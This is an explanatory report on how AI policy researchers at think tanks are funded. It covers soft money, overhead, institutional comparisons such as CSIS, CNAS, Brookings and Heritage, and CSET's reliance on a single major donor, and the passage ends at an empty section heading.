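# Self-fundraising and soft money in think tank careers for AI policy researchers

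## How a think tank researcher's post is paid for

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and advises officials, legislators and the public on it. *Washington's Think Tanks* (Singer, 2010) cites a University of Pennsylvania count of 393 in the District of Columbia, more than in any other city in the world. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (McGann, 2016) found that scholars have no agreed definition, because a broad one includes interest groups and government agencies, while a narrow one excludes RAND, which is generally called a think tank but gets most of its funding from government contracts.

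A think tank researcher who publishes under their own name usually has the title of fellow. Fellows tend to work in a program, a team with its own director, subject and often budget. Senior fellows often lead programs. Programs on AI governance (the study and design of laws, institutions and policies for AI) are organized the same way.

Think tanks pay for some research posts with hard money, which is lasting income such as an endowment or a central budget. They pay for many others with soft money, which somebody must raise again whenever a grant, gift or contract ends. Two fellows with the same title and work can be funded differently, and they may not notice until a grant runs out.

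Funding also differs in how freely the institution may spend it. Donors restrict project funding to a stated topic, product or program. The institution may spend general support, also called core or unrestricted funding, as it chooses. A three-year gift of general support is still soft money because it will end, but a director can use it to pay a fellow between projects, which project funding seldom allows.

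Lasting income is scarce. According to Singer, only a few of the older Washington institutions have endowments. On Think Tanks' *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines* (2026) reports preliminary results from a worldwide survey, in which 18 percent of think tanks relied mainly on general support and 70 percent worked on project grants of two years or less. The survey extends far beyond Washington, so its figures give a rough picture of the sector and may not describe any particular American institution.

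### Three types of think tank

Scholars usually sort American think tanks into three types. One is the "university without students", and Brookings is the standard example. These think tanks hire people with strong academic credentials to write books, monographs and long reports. Foundations, companies and individuals fund them, and the researchers have a large say in what they study, though McGann adds that funders have become more active in setting the agenda.

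Contract research organizations such as RAND and the Urban Institute hire similar people, but government agencies commission the work, choose most of the questions and receive the reports. A client can also control the findings. McGann recounts that in 1995 the US Agency for International Development refused to release a study of its programs in South Africa until a conclusion critical of them was removed.

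In an advocacy organisation, the leaders set the agenda and the staff write short papers meant to win current policy fights. The Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left are examples. Their money comes from foundations, companies and individuals, the same kinds of donor that finance a "university without students".

So an institution's type is a weaker guide to how secure its posts are than the way its donors give. Heritage collects small gifts from hundreds of thousands of people, partly by direct mail, and gifts that small seem unlikely to dictate the subject of a report. A foundation that funds a report at a more academic institution may well specify its subject. McGann warns that most think tanks do not fit neatly into any category and that the lines between categories are blurring.

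### The life of a grant

When a program has no money for a fellow's work on, say, export controls on AI chips, someone has to find a donor, and think tanks differ over whose job that is. On Think Tanks describes several arrangements. At one extreme, researchers draw no salary and live on the projects they bring in. Elsewhere they are salaried but have a personal fundraising target, which for a senior researcher covers their own pay, their assistants' pay and a contribution to the institution. Some think tanks set the target for a whole program, so that a well-connected senior fellow can raise money for a newcomer for a while. Others split the work with a central fundraising team or leave it entirely to the leadership. On Think Tanks prefers program targets to personal ones because personal targets are hardest on researchers who have yet to make a name or whose subject donors don't like.

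Job advertisements show how the split works. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a group of largely separate programs, wants the director of its Wadhwani AI center to identify grants and contracts, lead proposals, maintain relations with funders and secure the center's budget. CSIS has also sought an associate director of foundation relations for its central development, or fundraising, office to plan long-term foundation giving with the research programs. It says the office also seeks money from corporations, governments and individuals. The program provides the idea and the expertise, and the office handles much of the donor management.

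Staff below the director may also have to raise money. At the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the *Associate Director, AI Policy* leads the research agenda, develops proposals and cultivates donors. The job includes fundraising even though ITIF lists it as permanent.

Next the fellow and the donor agree on the topic and the products, such as a report, two private briefings and a public event. The proposal includes a budget and a timetable. Donors also look at who else is paying. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the program staff of the Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee, told the panel in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that grant application forms usually ask for an applicant's other sources of support. He felt safer recommending a grant if another foundation had already given, though an unexpected funder could also prompt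 questions. A first grant therefore helps a fellow win others, which puts fellows without one at a disadvantage.

The institution must then decide whether to accept the money and on what terms. Some institutions set written limits in advance. On Think Tanks reported that CIPS, an Indonesian think tank, requires at least half its income to come from private philanthropy and caps what any one company or government may give.

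Overhead comes in at this stage too. It is the share of a grant that the host institution takes for rent, administration and other common costs, and donors disagree about how much of it to pay:

- Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy*, a project grant includes 29 percent on top of project costs. A study of more than 130,000 American nonprofits, which the foundation commissioned, found this to be the lowest rate associated with financially healthy organisations.
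- Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a maximum of 10 percent for universities and community colleges, which matters for think tanks that sit inside a university.
- The Hewlett Foundation, in *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits’ work*, fixes no rate for American nonprofits and presumes 10 percent for universities.

These percentages apply to direct costs, not the whole grant. In Coefficient Giving's example, a $110 grant with $10 of overhead meets the 10 percent limit. A $100 grant with $10 of overhead would exceed it, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90. Funders also define overhead differently. MacArthur counts a project's share of the rent as a project cost, so its 29 percent covers fewer expenses than the same rate would at a funder that treats rent as overhead.

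When a donor pays less than the real cost of the work, someone else has to cover the rest. Struyk (2018), in *Donors’ best financial practice in granting to think tanks*, argued that low caps on overhead leave institutions without money for necessary administration, and that donors of general support make up the shortfall. He quoted Goran Buldioski, who directed a fund that gave such support, accusing project donors of "free riding" on it.

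Once the money arrives, the fellow writes and an administrator keeps the accounts. CSIS estimated in its *Program Coordinator* advertisement that the coordinator would spend about half their time on the AI center's finances. Struyk describes donors who forbid a think tank to move money between budget lines, or even hours between researchers, without explicit permission. At the British institution behind On Think Tanks' *Managing budgets in a Think Tank* (2015), unspent expense money could go to staff fees if the contract allowed it, and overspending on expenses reduced the days that researchers could charge.

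The donor also expects reports on what the money paid for. The people doing the policy work may have to write these themselves. At the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy* drafts reports for funders and helps with fundraising and budgets. A fellow on a one-year grant has to ask for renewal at about the time the fellow publishes their main report, before anyone can tell whether it changed a policy.

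### How large the grants are

The most concrete account of grant sizes and terms comes from Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. He wrote it in 2022, after six years of working on China in the think tank field. He reported that most corporate government-affairs teams gave under $250,000 per project and committed money for a year at most. Foreign governments also gave less than $250,000, one year at a time. Older foundations gave small sums on short timelines too. An ordinary think tank report cost $100,000 to $200,000, so a typical grant paid for about one report.

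These are a practitioner's estimates from China research, and prices have risen since. But in the 2026 survey, 70 percent were on grants of two years or less, which suggests that grant terms are still short. Exceptions include the large founding grant of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

### A worked budget

The following illustrative budget covers one year of a small program with a fellow at $130,000 and a research assistant at $65,000. The fellow's salary is realistic, because CSIS has offered $100,000 to $200,000 for a deputy director and senior fellow in its AI center, and ITIF has offered $110,000 to $155,000 for its associate director. The assistant's salary is an assumption, somewhat above the "mid-five figures" that Schneider gave for entry-level jobs in 2022.

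The first column of figures assumes round rates of 28 percent for benefits and 20 percent for overhead. The benefits rate is close to the national figure for private employers, whose benefits other than paid leave come to between 28 and 29 percent of pay in an earlier table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other two columns use the overhead rates of two actual donors and the 31.4 percent staff benefits rate in Georgetown University's *Institutional Information*, dated January 2023.

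| | Assumed rates | Georgetown benefits, Coefficient Giving's 10% overhead | Georgetown benefits, MacArthur's 29% overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two salaries | $195,000 | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Benefits | $54,600 | $61,230 | $61,230 |
| Travel, events, data and other costs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Subtotal | $279,600 | $286,230 | $286,230 |
| Overhead | $55,920 | $28,623 | $83,007 |
| **Needed for the year** | **$335,520** | **$314,853** | **$369,237** |
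| Two grants of $150,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| **Gap** | **$35,520** | **$14,853** | **$69,237** |

Two good grants, each enough to fund a full report by Schneider's estimate, would not support two people in any of the three cases. The middle column looks cheapest only because the donor pays less of the overhead. Georgetown's negotiated overhead rate is 26 percent for off-campus work and 56 percent for on-campus research. At the off-campus rate, overhead would come to about $74,400, and the university would have to find about $45,800 of that elsewhere.

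If one grant lapses, the remaining $150,000 leaves $125,000 after overhead at the assumed rates. The fellow's salary and benefits alone come to $166,400, so the grant covers the fellow for about nine months, with nothing for the assistant, travel or events. Letting the assistant go would not close the gap, because a fellow working alone with no other expenses still needs almost $200,000 a year including overhead.

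The institution can cover the difference from general support or reserves, if it has them. In emerging findings from On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report*, 40 percent of respondents held less than three months of reserves. If the institution can't cover the difference, the program shrinks or the fellow finds a new donor, who may well want work on a different topic. Programs also need funding to grow. When FAS advertised for an AI policy director to manage a multi-million dollar budget, it said that hires beyond two already planned would depend on funding. Such uncertainty is one reason mid-level posts are scarce.

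### How the money could affect the research

Money may steer the choice of topic. A fellow with a $35,000 funding gap has a reason to prefer the question a donor will pay for over the one that seems most important. McGann thought the growth of project funding could let a wealthy partisan donor set a think tank's agenda. The Center for Global Development, itself a think tank, has described many philanthropic institutions as moving toward smaller project grants. In 2009, according to Singer, lawyers for private military firms offered to help several think tanks raise six-figure sums if they would publish a study of such firms, and some accepted.

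Fundraising also takes time from research and advising officials. Schneider describes the average think tank researcher as too busy raising money and carrying out existing grants to do much unpaid work when Congress or an agency calls. A researcher whose post is funded by two one-year grants has to secure at least two renewals or replacements every year, in addition to writing proposals that fail.

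Reliance on donors also creates a reluctance to offend them. The donor who reads this year's report may decide on next year's salary, and a fellow can soften a finding or avoid a subject without being asked. Singer's test is whether an institution can give up the money when its aims and the donor's diverge. The program in the table would lose half its income if it gave up one grant.

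## Fundraising at CSIS, CNAS, Brookings and Heritage

After a fellow loses a grant, some think tanks can keep paying them for longer than others can. CSIS, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Brookings and the Heritage Foundation all have staff who write about AI policy, but they differ in who seeks the funding and in how freely a fellow may disagree with the institution.

### CSIS

CSIS studies foreign policy and security through dozens of programs, many of which overlap. In 2022 it had three separate teams working on China. They sometimes collaborated but could also compete for funding and projects. For a fellow, the program's finances matter more than those of CSIS as a whole.

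CSIS has little lasting income to share among its programs. According to the audited accounts in its *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2025), CSIS spent $65.0 million in the year to September 2024. It assigned $5.2 million of investment income to operations, equal to about 8 percent of that spending. Much of the endowment belongs to particular chairs and centers. The Freeman Chair in China Studies, for example, has an endowment gift of $3.84 million. CSIS spends about 4 percent of its endowment each year, so the gift provides around $154,000 a year, roughly one senior fellow's salary before benefits. A China team with no endowment would have to raise that amount every year.

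Programs also hold project money that donors have restricted to their subjects, and some hold far more than others:

| CSIS program | Restricted money used in the year | Left on September 30, 2024 | How long the balance would last at that pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wadhwani Center (AI) | $1.39 million | $4.35 million | 38 months |
| Geoeconomic Center | $1.23 million | $2.81 million | 28 months |
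| Technology Policy Program | $0.15 million | $0.13 million | 11 months |
| International Security Program | $1.92 million | $1.41 million | 9 months |
| Asia Programs | $6.49 million | $2.92 million | 5 months |
| Global Health | $1.47 million | $0.05 million | under 2 weeks |

The last column overstates the risk because it assumes no new money arrives. Global Health took in $1.1 million in new restricted money during the year, and a program may also have government contracts. Still, a fellow in Global Health depended on the next grant in a way that a fellow in the AI center did not.

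The AI center's reserves come largely from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee whose $5 million commitment founded it (CSIS, 2023). In the year to September 2024 the center added only $500,000 in restricted money and used almost three times as much, so its director will eventually have to find other donors. CSIS as a whole also relies on trustees, who owed $32.6 million of the $36.8 million in gifts that donors had promised but not yet paid. A trustee who donates has more ways to apply pressure than a foundation does, because the trustee can stop giving and also helps oversee the institution's leaders, although this is not evidence that Wadhwani has applied any.

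CSIS also takes money from companies with a direct interest in AI policy. Its *Corporations* list has Amazon and Qualcomm at $250,000 or more, Google and Microsoft at $100,000 to $249,999, and Meta and NVIDIA at $50,000 to $99,999. Its *Foundation and Nonprofit* list includes the Wadhwani Foundation, in the top band, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, at $100,000 to $249,999. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is listed at only $5,000 to $49,999.

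These lists do not match donors to programs, so Amazon's money may have paid for research on trade. A reader has to check a particular AI report to find out who paid for it. CSIS states on its *Financial Information* page that it discloses project support on its publication and event pages.

Government money can also end suddenly. CSIS received $9.5 million in federal grants and contracts in fiscal 2024, and the effect of President Trump's orders pausing or ending federal assistance was still uncertain in April 2025. Its spending under the federal awards it must itemize fell from $3.8 million in fiscal 2024 to $2.1 million in fiscal 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 400372* (2026), a copy of a federal filing. The orders may not be the only cause, and the figures leave out fixed-price grants, which brought in another $5.7 million in 2024.

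How much fundraising a CSIS fellow does depends on the post. CSIS's *Senior AI Technology Fellow* (2025) advertisement allots about 75 percent of the fellow's time to research and briefings, and the other 25 percent to proposals, grant reports, internal duties and work for other teams. The fellow helps the program director find funders, but the advertisement doesn't require the fellow to raise their own salary. More senior people do more fundraising. CSIS's *Deputy Director and Senior Fellow or Fellow* (2025) advertisement, for its Center for the Industrial Base, lists helping the director to "secure new and/or follow-on funding" among the duties. Central fundraisers also help. An older CSIS advertisement, *Director of Development Technology and Economics*, describes one who negotiates grant extensions and submits reports to donors.

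Two part-time posts at CSIS come much closer to making fellows pay for themselves. CSIS's *Senior Fellow* advertisement for work on India and strategic technology, which includes AI governance, offers a temporary appointment at $83.33 to $85 an hour. That is about $61,000 over a full year at the 14 hours a week that the fellow must be able to spend in the office. CSIS pays for the initial term, but the fellow has to raise money to stay. CSIS expects the fellow to cultivate donors and build a pipeline of funded projects, and success "will lead to an extension and shifting to full-time status". The *Senior Fellow* (2026) advertisement for work on Indian cities has the same terms, although CSIS labels the job "Full-Time/Regular" at the top. The two fellows share one assistant.

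Both fellows must keep their proposals within CSIS's "arms-length standards" for dealing with donors. CSIS also names everyone who gives $5,000 or more, according to its *Our Donors* page, and its *Ethics & Accountability* page rules out lobbying the US government for companies or other governments. These rules protect a report once a fellow is writing it, but they do less to protect a fellow whose next contract depends on finding a donor who likes the topic.

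### CNAS

CNAS, which works on national security and defense, lists five people on its development team, who share fundraising with program directors. Its *Program Director and Senior Fellow* (2023) advertisement gave the head of its technology program a fundraising role alongside that team.

The evidence is thinner for fellows. CNAS's *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* advertisement offers a three-year appointment and lists expertise in AI and security as strongly preferred. Its *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program* advertisement, for an assistant to a fellow who studies AI risks, also offers a three-year appointment. A fixed term suggests soft money, but it doesn't show that fellows must raise their own salaries. Applicants would do well to ask who is expected to raise the money for a fourth year.

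Several of CNAS's AI donors are publicly known, including Open Philanthropy. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for work on AI and security by Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher. It also recommended $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on the risks of militarized AI. A $400,352 grant paid for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to talk to officials about technological risks. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant had financed his report on losing control of advanced technology.

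Those grants are some years old, but in June 2024 Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) a grant for two years of work on quantum technology and AI, including unofficial talks with China and Russia about military AI. The grant renewed earlier funding, so CNAS has kept at least one AI donor for more than one grant.

Such grants are small compared with the cost of a program. Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc* page, which draws on CNAS's tax filing, puts spending by CNAS's energy and economics program at $1.6 million in the year to September 2024. A program of that size would need about fourteen grants the size of Scharre's every year.

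CNAS also relies on the defense industry. Large Pentagon contractors gave it $6.6 million between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 analysis of think tank donors. Only the Atlantic Council received more from these contractors. Some of them may want to sell AI to the military, which would give them a different interest in CNAS's AI work than a foundation worried about AI risk has.

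CNAS's written rules are fairly strict. In its letters accepting contributions, it makes its intellectual independence and full control of the content a condition of the gift. It takes no institutional positions, so a fellow may contradict a colleague. It names its donors every year and generally refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for individuals. But it also tells potential corporate partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations", which they can presumably do at a private dinner without editing a report.

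One older case shows what the rules leave open. The Quincy Institute, drawing on reporting by The Intercept, describes a $250,000 payment to CNAS in 2016 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that had been an obstacle to the United Arab Emirates importing armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then the head of CNAS, sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. After reading the finished study, he wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". The emails show that the ambassador helped define the question and was pleased with the answer, but they do not show that he dictated the answer.

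### Brookings

Brookings's donor lists are long and varied. Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll 2025 Fiscal Year* (2026), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, lists the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Nike founder Phil Knight among donors of $2 million or more. Amazon is in the $500,000 to $999,999 band, as is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data. A separate list, Brookings Institution's *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026), also places Amazon and Google.org in that band.

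As at CSIS, these gifts are to the whole institution, so they do not show who pays for research on AI. The donor list also does not show who secured each gift. No document cited here shows that Brookings fellows have to raise their own salaries, and a donor list could not show whether they do.

Brookings does not let companies, corporate foundations or governments give anonymously, and it considers other donors' requests for anonymity case by case. Four anonymous donors appear in the top three bands of the Honor Roll, and together they gave at least $4 million, based on the lower limits of those bands. Brookings Institution's *donor guidelines* subject foreign funders to a review of matters such as their democratic status and human rights record, and require them to accept the institution's principles of research independence. Brookings says foreign governments typically provide less than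 5 percent of its funding, which is still a lot of money at an institution of its size. The Quincy Institute counted $17.1 million from foreign governments to Brookings since 2019, the second-highest total among the 50 think tanks it studied.

The best-known evidence about company donors at Brookings is *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*, an August 2016 New York Times investigation by Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams. They used internal documents to trace Brookings's dealings with Lennar, a home builder that wanted support for an $8 billion redevelopment in San Francisco. Lennar gave Brookings $400,000 in all. Brookings promised a mutually beneficial relationship, promoted the project and made a Lennar executive a senior fellow. Brookings replied that it did not compromise its integrity for donors.

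The documents are strong evidence because people wrote them at the time, without expecting outsiders to read them. They establish that a donor received useful publicity. It is harder to say whether Brookings's experts on cities would have judged the project differently without the money, since they may well have already favored this kind of redevelopment.

### Heritage

Heritage looks like the opposite of CSIS because its leaders can decide how to spend its pool of small gifts. An analyst paid from that pool should have less need to find a personal donor, though no document cited here shows how Heritage pays each analyst.

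In exchange, Heritage analysts have less freedom to disagree. Under its "one voice" policy, staff are expected to support the institution's position in public. A CNAS fellow who opposes a colleague's view on AI regulation can publish a rebuttal, but a Heritage analyst has to make the argument before the institution settles its position, and must keep quiet or leave if they lose. Pressure on analysts therefore comes from the president and senior managers, who have to keep the institution's supporters happy. Many small donors can exert pressure together, since a position that angers conservatives in general could cost Heritage thousands of gifts at once.

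A dispute at Heritage in late 2025 showed how much a leader's decisions can affect staff. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, publicly defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson after Carlson interviewed the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Several trustees resigned in the following weeks, and in December more than a dozen employees left for Advancing American Freedom, a group founded by former vice president Mike Pence. The dispute was about Roberts's conduct and Heritage's direction, not any fellow's research, but employees who objected could not easily separate their reputations from his.

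Heritage also takes money from foundations and companies, which limits the contrast with the other three. It has accepted gifts from Pentagon contractors, but a Heritage vice president told the Quincy Institute that it had since decided to refuse defense industry money to avoid "even the perception of influence". Heritage doesn't publish a list of corporate donors, so outsiders cannot check that claim or find out whether technology companies help fund its work on AI.

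### How much outsiders can check

The Quincy Institute scored 50 prominent American think tanks on how openly they disclose their donors. A think tank earned one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year and keeping it free of anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. It earned two more stars for listing exact dollar amounts, or one more for sorting donors into at least four funding bands.

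Nine think tanks (18 percent) scored four or five stars and counted as transparent. The analysis gives ten at one point, but only nine brings the total to 50. CSIS and CNAS each received four stars, as did the Quincy Institute, which scored itself. Another 23 think tanks (46 percent) were partly transparent. The Quincy Institute cites Brookings's anonymous donors as an example of this group's practices. The remaining 18 (36 percent) scored zero.

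For AI policy, the scores are more useful than the money totals published with them. The Quincy Institute's database covers funding from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It includes a few technology firms, such as IBM and Palantir, because of their defense or intelligence work, but not technology companies in general or foundations. A think tank could get most of its AI budget from Google and Coefficient Giving without either gift appearing in the database.

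A high score also doesn't mean that donors have no influence. CNAS, which wrote the Emirati study, has four stars. Disclosure helps only those readers who check for conflicts of interest.

### Influence and selection

A donor can get agreeable research by making a researcher change what they write, or by finding one who already agrees and paying for more of their work. The second approach doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but policymakers may still hear far more from one side.

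*No Such Thing as a Free Donation*, by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, examines think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. According to the Quincy Institute, they sampled 45 think tanks and interviewed dozens of current and former staff, as well as grant managers. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping such weapons deployed. Interviewees described self-censorship and, in some cases, censorship at a donor's direction. One grant manager said that a recipient knows "they might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal".

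This is good evidence that self-censorship happens, since people inside the system had little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence of how often it happens, because every think tank in the sample took money from interested parties, so the study has no comparison group. Nuclear policy also differs from AI policy in its donors, several of whom build or deploy the weapons. AI policy has some similar donors, such as the companies on CSIS's list, but the foundations that fund it often have no product to sell.

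Egeland and Pelopidas also found a selection effect. In their account, the most generous funders affect "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive". A critic of nuclear deterrence might never hear from a donor, and so never produce a report that could be censored.

Examples of influence on a finished text are rarer and tend to be ambiguous. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia. It dropped that demand after an email exchange among its security experts. The center had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally, but the experts may have thought the demand unwise. At the Atlantic Council, the Emirati ambassador commented on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her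 main argument.

The grants to CNAS for Scharre and Danzig look more like selection than influence. Open Philanthropy paid for named people to work on subjects they already knew. Danzig's second grant was for spreading ideas he had already published, so the foundation had no need to change his mind. A foundation that believes AI is dangerous will look for experts who take the danger seriously, much as a defense company will look for experts who favor a strong military.

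To show influence, an investigator needs drafts, emails, or a researcher whose views shifted after the money arrived. Showing selection requires knowing who applied for a grant and was turned down, but donor lists include only those who gave money.

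## CSET, Coefficient Giving and the small number of AI governance funders

Most of the programs described so far run on a series of short grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), by contrast, began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from a single donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A program funded by $250,000 grants would need 44 of them every year to match CSET's $11 million a year.

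Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it wanted officials to get better advice about AI. It thought the national security world cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It also saw risks in the grant. CSET might draw attention to AI so early that the government regulated it badly, and the plan depended on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organization. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

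Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money under his successor, Dewey Murdick. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $38.9 million over three years for general support. CSET put the increase at $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

### What the money bought

According to Schneider, CSET had a data team of nine and more than 30 analysts in 2022. It could buy commercial datasets and run surveys that other think tanks couldn't afford. He estimated that some of its reports cost more than $750,000, several times the usual price. Its researchers also had time to answer questions from agencies and congressional offices.

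The long grant gave people time to learn a subject. Schneider's examples are Saif Khan, a former lawyer who became a leading expert on semiconductor policy within two years, and Remco Zwetsloot, whose PhD was on something else and who did the same for high-skilled immigration. Murdick said the funding let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables".

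Schneider was urging philanthropists to fund China research on the same model, so he had a reason to describe CSET favorably. He has also said that CSET exists only because funders trusted Matheny. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he recalled trying for years, without success, to interest the same circle of funders in competition with China. If he is right, a researcher with an equally good plan but without Matheny's reputation would probably not have got the grant.

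### Criticism of CSET's reliance on one donor

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) described CSET as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. It quoted academics who feared that the foundation's grantees were steering Congress's attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present problems such as bias, misinformation and weak privacy. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, also objected that lawmakers might not know who was paying for the advice they received.

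CSET replied that it had full discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized the harms AI already causes. Its staff's views lend this some support. In 2025 Helen Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, told ChinaTalk that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that human-level AI was close. More than six years of funding from a foundation that takes that possibility very seriously had apparently not persuaded them. But Toner was describing her own staff, and she was also hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI systems and hoped to do more such work.

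So a CSET analyst could disagree with Open Philanthropy about AI, but CSET as a whole could not easily have done without its money.

### CSET's search for other donors

The Hoya reported in 2021, in *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, that CSET relied on money from outside the university. With the 2025 deadline approaching, CSET promised in its *2023 Annual Report* to diversify its funding. The gifts that followed were much smaller. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $275,000 for 12 months in October 2024, according to its *Georgetown University* grant record, which is one-fortieth of what the founding grant provided each year.

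CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 13 donors who gave that year. Google.org and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave at least $1 million. The Hewlett Foundation and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, were among four donors in the next band down, and Apple and NVIDIA gave less. The list includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving.

The lower limits of the bands add up to about $2.45 million, less than a quarter of the founding grant's yearly value. The real total could be much higher because the top band has no upper limit. CSET may also have been spending earlier grants in 2025, so the list does not prove a shortfall or a break with Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor above $10 million on the longer list in CSET's *Funding Policy*.

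CSET researchers now help look for funding. In its September 2026 advertisement for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, CSET asks the successful candidate to contribute to proposals and reports for funders and to join meetings with current and prospective donors. A development team shares this work, so the arrangement is still far from requiring fellows to raise their own salaries.

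### How concentrated the funding is

CSET's situation would matter less if AI governance had many large donors. Public estimates from August 2026 suggest that it doesn't, although they cover all AI safety work, including technical research:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
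| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$541 million** | **$1,780 million** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **74%** | **56%** |

These shares exclude two small funds with only one annual figure each. Including them at about $13 million a year would lower the 2025 share to 72 percent and leave the 2026 share at 56 percent.

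The numbers are rough. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only grants it has made public. Longview advises wealthy donors as well as running its own funds, and its 2026 figure comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another. Some of the funders also share donors. The investor Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, have given money to one of the smaller funders.

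Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the amount for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. The 2025 total falls within this range, though the comparison is only a partial check.

None of these totals separates policy work from the rest, and separating them would be hard. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance. The foundation guessed that governance made up less than 90 percent of the work for 15 of these grants, and less than 35 percent for 11 of those 15.

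Coefficient Giving's share of the money for AI governance could be higher than its share of the funding in the table, because some of the other funders listed mostly support technical research, and a think tank fellow can't use that money. But it could also be lower, because the table leaves out Hewlett, Carnegie, Google and other donors that pay for policy work but don't count as AI safety funders.

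### The argument that Coefficient Giving acts like a single buyer

In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors argued that although AI safety has several funders, many grantees are in much the same position as sellers in a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. His test was whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest one withdrew. He thought no other funder could do so for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

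CSET would have failed that test in its first years, because it needed about $10 million a year and no other donor on its list has given that much in total.

According to this argument, relying on one main funder has several drawbacks. One program officer, with limited time and information, can determine whether an organization survives, and the whole field comes to share that officer's blind spots. Grantees start to plan around the funder, and the adviser had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. A scandal or financial collapse at the main funder would hit everyone at once, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did on a smaller scale in 2022. A foundation that assesses $100 million grants may also be too slow for somebody who needs $100,000 before their savings run out.

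He concluded that two foundations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He acknowledged a conflict of interest: he advises donors for a living and runs his own fund, so he would probably gain if new donors spread their money around. The conflict doesn't affect the test, which anyone can apply to a grantee's accounts.

He also considered several objections. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from existing foundations or make worse grants for some years. The shortage seems real. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that most of the tens of billions of dollars philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety and governance is held up because there are so few advisers. New foundations might also hire people with the same views as the old ones, which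 would add money but not much disagreement. And two funders may unknowingly pay for the same project, or spend time making sure they don't.

The most serious objection to having more funders is that at least one of them is more likely to back something harmful. If each funder independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and funding it, the chance that at least one of five funders pays for it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

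The same arithmetic helps good projects. If each funder has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that five independent funders all reject it is only about 0.2 percent. Both effects are weaker in practice because funders talk to each other and know the same people.

Harmful projects are a particular worry in policy work, where experts disagree about which changes are safer. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or move development to less careful countries. It illustrated the problem with two $1 million grants that each have a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The first otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40. The second also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which lowers its expected value to 20.

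The adviser answered that he wanted a handful of large funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who consult each other before acting. He pointed out that a lone funder can also make a harmful grant, and has no peer to dissuade it. This seems right for organizations that already depend on one donor, although how much disagreement new foundations would bring depends on whom they hire.

### Coefficient Giving's own case for more funders

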